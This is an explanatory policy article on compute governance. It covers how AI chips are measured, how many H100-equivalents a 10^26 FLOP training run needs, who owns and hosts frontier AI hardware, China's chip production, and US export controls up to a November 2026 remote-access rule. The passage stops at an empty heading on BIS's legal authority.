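# Compute governance when frontier AI hardware is spread among many states and firms

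## What is compute governance?

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware as a point of control over artificial intelligence (AI); "compute" is short for computing power. Governments already practice some forms of it. They restrict exports of advanced chips and subsidize chip factories and national computing centers, and they have ordered companies to report very large training projects. They focus on hardware because it is scarce, takes up space and draws electricity, whereas data, software and finished AI models are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

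*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for compute governance that most later work repeats. When it was written, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China, and Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Rival states, cloud companies and state-backed projects now hold large amounts of their own hardware, and this spread removes conditions that part of the case depends on.

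### Chips, training and inference

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. This work divides easily, so the chip has many small units that run at the same time, each multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend are accelerators. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, needs thousands of them. Operators connect the chips with fast links so that they can exchange results as they work. The linked chips form a cluster, and the building that houses it is a data center.

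A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the chips repeatedly run data through the network, measure how far the output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, computes an output from an input without changing the weights.

One inference takes very little computing compared with a training run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. But models can serve millions of users, and most AI computing goes to inference. In estimates from 2021, Amazon's cloud division put the share at 90% of its workload, and Nvidia put it at 80 to 90%. Training a frontier model occupies a large, conspicuous cluster for months, but the resulting model is a file that a thief or a careless employee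 can copy, and anyone who has the file can run it on equipment too small for a regulator to notice. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on deployment alone would come too late for the most severe risks.

### The units

Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

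Clusters contain different chips, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. The conversion is a little rough because two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory and in the links between chips, and both affect how fast a model trains.

United States export law uses another measure, total processing performance (TPP). A chip can handle short, imprecise numbers faster than long, precise ones, so the same chip could look twice as powerful in one number format as in another if the law counted only operations per second. TPP corrects for this by multiplying the rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the total for many chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule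 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12,000,000 aggregate TPP with about 750 H100s, which also works out to 16,000 each.

TPP does not cover memory, so regulators also limit memory speed in a rule on sales to China. Under the rule, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a chip qualifies for easier review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory.

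### A run of 10^26 FLOP

A US executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size no publicly known model had reached by February 2024. How many H100s would a run of that size need?

At its peak, an H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real training falls well short of this because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At an assumed 40% utilization, each chip does 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or about 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29,000 chips.

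| Unit | One H100 | The whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 x 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Useful rate at 40% utilization | 4 x 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.2 x 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Work done in 100 days | 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 29,000 |
| TPP | 16,000 | about 460 million |

The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilization, the run needs nearly 39,000 chips. Finishing in 50 days requires 58,000. Training with 8-bit numbers, at double the rate and the same utilization, requires only about 14,500, and Sastry and colleagues note that training increasingly uses such shorter formats. A developer willing to wait longer can use fewer chips, but 750 H100s would take more than ten years.

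The number of chips determines how much electricity they need. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 29,000 of these chips draw about 37 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

### Four properties, and what happens to them when hardware spreads

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why hardware is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Large clusters are detectable. Chips are excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them. Computing power is quantifiable. And the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which they say strengthens the other three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives much the same list, as does Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

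Concentration is the property most directly at stake when hardware spreads. In 2024, one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC depended on those machines, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-center graphics chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes two facts under concentration: few factories make advanced chips, and few companies own enough of them to build frontier AI. Ownership can spread while manufacturing stays concentrated, since a dozen governments can buy large clusters while TSMC still makes every chip in them. More owners means more parties must agree to a rule, but a manufacturing chokepoint disappears only when others learn to manufacture. Ansari judges that the window for using such chokepoints is narrowing, and Sastry and colleagues had earlier cautioned that the supply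 chain could change.

Chips remain excludable when they spread among many states and firms, but the power to exclude passes to whoever holds them. The holder can always disconnect a chip, and one user's computation takes up capacity that another cannot use at the same time. Information has neither feature, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A supplier that could once refuse a sale cannot cut off a cluster already in another country unless it built some remote control into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that excludability also makes hardware politically contested, since some countries already use it against others.

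Detectability suffers less when ownership spreads, at least for large sites. A 37-megawatt load, with its cooling plant and power lines, looks the same whoever owns it. But a domestic regulator can read permits and electricity contracts, while a foreign government relies on satellites and spies. There are also more places to search, and an owner can put a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Sastry et al. and Ansari warn that spreading training over many smaller sites would make detection even harder. Finding a data center also reveals little about what its chips are computing.

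Quantifiability is the property least weakened by the spread of hardware. An H100 has the same peak rate in Texas, Riyadh or Shenzhen, and chips are easy to count for anyone with access to them. The early literature gave too little weight to the need for access. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, but Ansari points out that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

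Even if all four properties held, FLOP would be an imperfect measure of danger. Training compute predicts general capability fairly well, but narrow models, for instance in biology, may be hazardous at a small fraction of the size. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the hardware that a given capability needs. Rules on hardware therefore suit the largest general-purpose systems and work for a limited time after each new capability appears.

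### Three levers and three kinds of dispersal

Policies that act on hardware can deny access, set conditions on use or require transparency. Denial stops a party from getting chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing power, as the US controls of October 2022 did for Chinese buyers. Under conditions on use, a party can have the hardware if it respects limits on what it runs, or for whom. Under transparency rules, a party keeps its hardware but must declare what it has and let others check it.

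A single export rule can set a condition on how a data center operator uses its chips and also deny a Chinese customer access to them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency for export controls, issued a rule on data centers anywhere in the world that give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Chips bound for such a center need a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already in place if the operator later begins to serve such a customer.

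The rule also exposes an ambiguity in the word "spread". Hardware can disperse in location, in ownership, or in the ability to make it, and the consequences are different:

- An American cloud company fills a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips. Only the location has dispersed. US law still reaches the owner, while Malaysian officials control access to the building.
- A government buys Nvidia chips for a sovereign cluster, one that it owns or controls for national purposes. Ownership has dispersed too. The exporter can refuse the next shipment but cannot take back the last one.
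- A Chinese factory makes Ascend chips for a Chinese cluster. Now the ability to make chips has dispersed, and foreign governments can withhold only the tools, materials and components that the factory still imports.

By renting, a customer can use chips that it neither owns nor hosts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes renting as a way around any check that depends on where chips are or where they were shipped.

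Denial weakens most when chipmaking spreads. Conditions on use depend on someone having legal or technical leverage over the supplier or the operator, so they weaken as ownership passes to rival states. Transparency can in principle work under all three kinds of dispersal, since nobody has to take hardware away. But it requires the holder's consent and a way to check whether the holder is telling the truth.

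### Provers, verifiers and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security to describe that checking. The prover tries to show that it keeps the rules, and the verifier checks. A prover may be a company or a government. In an agreement between two rival states, each would be both prover and verifier.

Suppose a state has promised not to train any model with 10^26 FLOP or more without agreed safety tests, and it declares a cluster of 29,000 H100s. It could cheat in four ways. It could misreport what the cluster computed. It could truthfully report a run that breaks the rule and hope that nobody notices the missing tests. It could use the declared cluster for extra work without reporting it. Or it could train the model on an undeclared cluster.

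Baker and colleagues build their framework on this division between declared and undeclared compute. To check declared compute, a verifier confirms that the reports are accurate and that the reported activity complies. To rule out undeclared compute, the verifier confirms that the known clusters did nothing else and that no large hidden clusters exist. For a known cluster, the verifier can compare its capacity with the declared work. If the cluster could have done 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and the declared work adds up to 6 x 10^25, the verifier can ask what happened to the rest. The verifier can't make this comparison for a cluster it doesn't know about.

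The framework covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The example run is well within that range but far from the top of it. They write that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025, and that verifiers might sensibly set the threshold at that level. A few dozen chips running a stolen model fall outside the definition.

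A cheating prover needs only one gap, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would expose a false report nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, a rational cheat builds the hidden cluster. A prover might instead combine violations across declared and hidden clusters, each too small to trigger a check. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the limit for the whole agreement.

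## How widely is AI hardware spread?

Ownership of AI hardware became more concentrated through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale.

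### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned around 5 million, mostly in its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned roughly 1.1 million, or just over 5%, which was less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers owned. The Chinese share had been falling.

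Epoch AI bases these figures on sales. It uses reported revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each designer sold, then assigns the chips to buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the result against Microsoft's and Meta's reported spending on equipment. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. The chips that Nvidia adapted for the Chinese market and all of Huawei's Ascends go into a single category for China. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from peak processing rates for 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

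The estimate is weakest for the roughly one quarter of the total that belongs neither to the five hyperscalers nor to China, because Epoch can identify the owners of only some of it. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the highest figure would bring Chinese holdings to 2.7 million, a little over half of Google's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch uses for OpenAI's data centers, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, toward the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips.

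Peak arithmetic probably overstates China's share of AI computing capacity, too. Epoch also has an index of how many AI agent requests the world's chips could serve at once, accounting for memory and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, says that Nvidia's Blackwell generation provides about 73% of that capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

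The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. The total grew 2.6-fold, from about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to roughly 31 million in mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is nearly twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But Anthropic, which had rented almost all its hardware, planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, and Nvidia reported that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Ownership may therefore have begun to spread again, at least among American companies.

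### Where the chips are

Chips can be counted by destination as well as by owner. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished part, so customs records give a fair picture of where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) describes this method. Using it, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China made itself. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

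The American share of new computing power rose from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Data centers have still multiplied abroad because new capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Other countries therefore receive more computing power each year even though their share is falling.

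If the United States has 72% and China 10%, then Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan, Southeast Asia and the rest of the world share the remaining 18%. Of the mid-2026 stock, that would be between 5 and 6 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google alone owned six months earlier.

State-backed clusters outside the two leading countries fall within this 18%. Their operating capacity is hard to establish, partly because popular rankings count planned sites along with working ones. For example, Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* credits ten countries with the computing power of 79 million H100s. That is far more than the industry had sold, so the ranking must include unbuilt clusters. It also describes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as having few but extremely powerful clusters, which may reflect their plans more than their running hardware. Federal Reserve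 staff (2026) used Epoch's cluster data more carefully. They charted existing systems up to July 2025 separately from projects planned through 2030, and warned that the Chinese figures were a lower bound.

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an analysis of known clusters cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Based on the world stock at the end of 2025, that would be less than a million H100-equivalents across all public and private clusters in the member states. There is no comparable published figure for operating capacity in the Gulf states or India, and Epoch's ownership data has no separate category for governments.

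But a small share of the world's computing power can be enough for a large training run. The example run of 10^26 FLOP uses 29,000 H100s, about 0.15% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. A government could own that many and barely show up in any table of national shares.

### Owners, users and hosts

Renting distorts counts of chips both by owner and by location. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. If each is at least as fast as an H100, they could handle the example run. These chips are listed under the cloud company in an ownership table and under Malaysia in a customs table, so China's total is too low in both.

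American developers also depend on hardware that others own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
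| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Because new chips take weeks or months to install, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were probably running at that point. Josh You concludes in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five developers probably used fewer than half of the chips that were running. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems for advertising and social media, or served smaller developers.

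Users can also change much faster than owners. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built. The deal transferred the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten example runs at once, without any chips being moved or sold.

The same separation makes it hard to say how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, added up legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and rentals abroad, but warned that its total was reliable only to within an order of magnitude. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that covers the same four sources.

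| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | Includes smuggled chips | Includes rentals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese owners | End of 2025 | 1.1 million | No | No |
| The same, plus median smuggling | End of 2025 | 1.8 million | Yes | No |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | Yes | Yes |

Some of the increase down the table is real growth during 2026, and some comes from counting more kinds of access. Rentals matter most for large training runs. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that they made up about a fifth of all Chinese computing power but a third of the computing power in clusters large enough for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rented hardware is also highly concentrated. Three data centers in the Malaysian state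 of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access targets these rentals.

### How many chips can China make?

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and analysts often treat it as a proxy for the country. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is far wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even the ends of the estimates most favorable to Huawei raise that figure only to 6%. The main reason is that Huawei's chips are less powerful. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the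 speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory currently limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Half of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 therefore use slower memory. Another 430,000 depend on Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 and HBM that it smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on other smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 have HBM made in China. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

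Chinese memory production is growing, so processors should become the tighter limit later in the decade. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Past output also overstates what China can make alone, because many of the processors in Huawei's 2025 flagship reportedly came from TSMC. Imports could add computing power sooner than Chinese factories can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

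Huawei compensates by joining more chips together. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips at high speed, while a comparable Nvidia rack has 72 chips. This works, but it uses more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a working data center in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. At that ratio, the example run would draw about 61 megawatts, compared with 37 on H100s.

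Horinger could in theory do nearly three such runs at once, but it would manage less in practice because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chips' capacity idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Otherwise, they can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

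### Why 20 million chips do not make 690 frontier developers

Twenty million H100-equivalents could support about 690 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at 29,000 H100-equivalents per run. This is a useful upper limit, but a poor guide to how many actors could carry out such a run.

Some of the chips were still in crates or half-built data centers. With 12 to 16 million running, the limit falls to about 410 to 550 runs. Those chips were also spread over many sites, and a training run needs tens of thousands of chips connected by fast links. Most were used for other work. OpenAI, for example, split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

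The five hyperscalers own 71%, enough for 490 of the 690 runs, so the limit mostly reflects how many times the same few companies could do the run. NDTV cites a price of more than $7 billion for a system of 200,000 chips, which suggests about $1 billion for 29,000. Many governments and large companies could afford to enter at that price, but they would also need engineers who can keep such a cluster working for months, which few organizations have done.

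Training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models. Probably only the five American developers in the table above and a handful of Chinese ones have both the hardware and a leading model. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips being used for six leading models from four Chinese labs.

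The frontier has also moved well beyond 29,000 chips. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, so Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The 20 million H100-equivalents would fill only about 17 sites of that size.

However, less hardware does not mean proportionally weaker models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but finds that leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes part of this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hardware counts are therefore better evidence of who could carry out a very large training run than of who could soon have a dangerous model.

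### Concentrated, spread among allies, or spread among rivals

Whether a policy on compute can work depends on which of three situations it has to operate in.

In the **concentrated** case, a few companies under one government own most frontier-scale hardware, and that government and its allies control the chip supply. The government can regulate the main developers through domestic law, and a refusal to sell chips is a serious threat to everyone else.

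**Spread among allies.** Many friendly states and their companies own clusters large enough for frontier training, but they all buy their hardware from the same few suppliers. No single regulator has authority over every owner, but the suppliers' governments keep some leverage, and the owners have reasons to cooperate with one another.

**Spread among rivals.** At least two states that are hostile to each other own frontier-scale clusters and can replace or enlarge them with chips from their own factories. None of them can stop another by withholding chips, so any shared limit has to depend on transparency.

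The evidence for 2026 best fits the concentrated situation. The American share of new hardware is rising, five companies own most existing hardware, and Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. State-backed clusters in the Gulf, Europe and India may be starting to spread hardware among allies, but all countries outside the United States and China together hold less than a fifth of the total.

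Whether China already counts as a rival with its own chips depends on the size of training run that a rule is meant to catch. Horinger, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, is large enough on paper for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But Huawei's entire output for 2026 would not be enough to fill one site the size of Colossus 2.

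## What can export controls still deny?

Export controls apply to goods that have not yet been delivered, so a cluster already running in Inner Mongolia or Riyadh keeps running after a cutoff. The cutoff affects the owner later, when they try to expand, get spare parts or move to newer chips. The delay ranges from days to years, depending on which step of the supply chain a government blocks.

### The chokepoints, from lithography to rented chips

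| Point of supply | Main suppliers | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands, Japan |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist packaging companies | Mainly Taiwan |
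| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies and data center operators | The host country and the operator's home country |

The United States has direct authority over only some of the entries in this table. It claims jurisdiction over much of the rest through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The claim covers AI chips sent anywhere in the world and, according to National Law Review, still applies after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server.

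Export controls on lithography take the longest to have an effect. Chinese foundries cannot buy the most advanced machines, but they can keep using the older ones they own for many years, so a ban on further sales of older machines would mostly limit factories that China has not yet built. Those sales continue, and ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Withholding maintenance would work faster, because the machines need regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers.

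A foundry that refuses an order cuts off new processors within months, roughly the time a wafer spends in the factory. But it is hard for a foundry to know who placed the order. TSMC reportedly made many of Huawei's processors although US rules barred it from doing so. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has official approval or if they show that the chip falls outside the limits.

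Cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can take about two years to have much effect if the buyer expects it. The United States restricted HBM in December 2024 through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Huawei's stockpile from that year, supplemented by smuggled HBM, still supplies the memory for more than a quarter of the Ascend chips it is expected to make in 2026. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on China's own memory factories.

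Control over packaging adds little leverage by itself. A Taiwanese plant can stop a chip within weeks by refusing to package it, but China has a large packaging industry that can serve its own foundries. Packaging is more useful as a checkpoint, because the packaging company handles the finished part and can report what it contains.

A ban on finished chips quickly stops a country's computing capacity from growing, but it doesn't remove the capacity the country already has. The world's computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a country that could neither buy nor make more chips would see its share of the total halve in about nine months, though its absolute capacity would hardly change. A cluster that can complete the 10^26 FLOP run this year can complete another next year, so a ban can keep a rival behind the advancing frontier but can't push it back below a fixed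 threshold.

A government can take away rented computing power even after the chips are in place, because the operator can end a tenant's access in a day. This exposes Chinese developers, who rent a large part of their frontier-scale capacity.

### From the first controls to the H200

The US began controlling exports of AI chips on October 7, 2022, and BIS has revised the rules repeatedly to close loopholes that buyers had found. The original test for a chip included the speed of its links to other chips, so a designer could avoid the controls by slowing the links. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that criterion with performance density, or processing power relative to the area of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the same changes extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to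 stop resale through intermediaries, and brought the limits on chipmaking tools closer to Dutch and Japanese ones.

The broadest attempt was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. It would also have restricted exports of some advanced models' weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the official reasons were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations.

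In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China itself. BIS had until then refused licenses for high-performance AI chips by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell. The government raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

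The rule text in the Federal Register requires that exports not use foundry capacity that American customers need and that the Chinese buyer screen for unauthorized remote users. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. This cap could greatly limit exports. Exporting three million H200s, the Council on Foreign Relations' example, would require shipping six million to American customers, more than all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But Nvidia said in its most recent earnings call that it had stopped selling H200s to China, so the licensing route is open but unused.

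### The remote-access rule of November 2026

As sales to China fell, data centers in nearby countries bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that observers regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers of AI chips. The United States responded with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

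An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the center gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule applies to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter also counts as knowing about the access if it is aware that such access is highly probable. BIS reviews applications case by case.

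National Law Review calculates that the limit equals 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is less than 3% of the 29,000 H100s in the example run. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but a limit this low also covers data centers that only run finished models or train small ones. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much every year without a license.

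BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites work as one system, the total is 12.7 million and the exporter needs a license. The sites need only a digital connection to count as linked, not a dedicated cable.

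To show that it lacked knowledge, an exporter must collect the results of checks on the data center's customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

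The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in importing them. Data centers that already provided such access have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes only a vague warning that data centers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions".

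This rule leaves two gaps. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips were not exported, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Texas without triggering it. It also exempts computing power used for recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement and the customer uses the computing power for nothing else. The same chips can train a language model, and an exporter would find it hard to tell from outside which use the customer was making of them.

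Separately from the limit on rentals, exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the chips, their destination and their users. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor without a license for each shipment, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies. BIS has threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

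The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip is unrestricted if its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in China, one of the five countries or certain others. The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for the easier of the two kinds of authorization and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

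The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. This leaves the United States without a general limit on how much computing power a friendly country can import. A government in Europe or India that wants a sovereign cluster needs an American license only if its country is on one of the narrower lists or its data center serves Chinese companies above the limit.

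### Does BIS have the authority?

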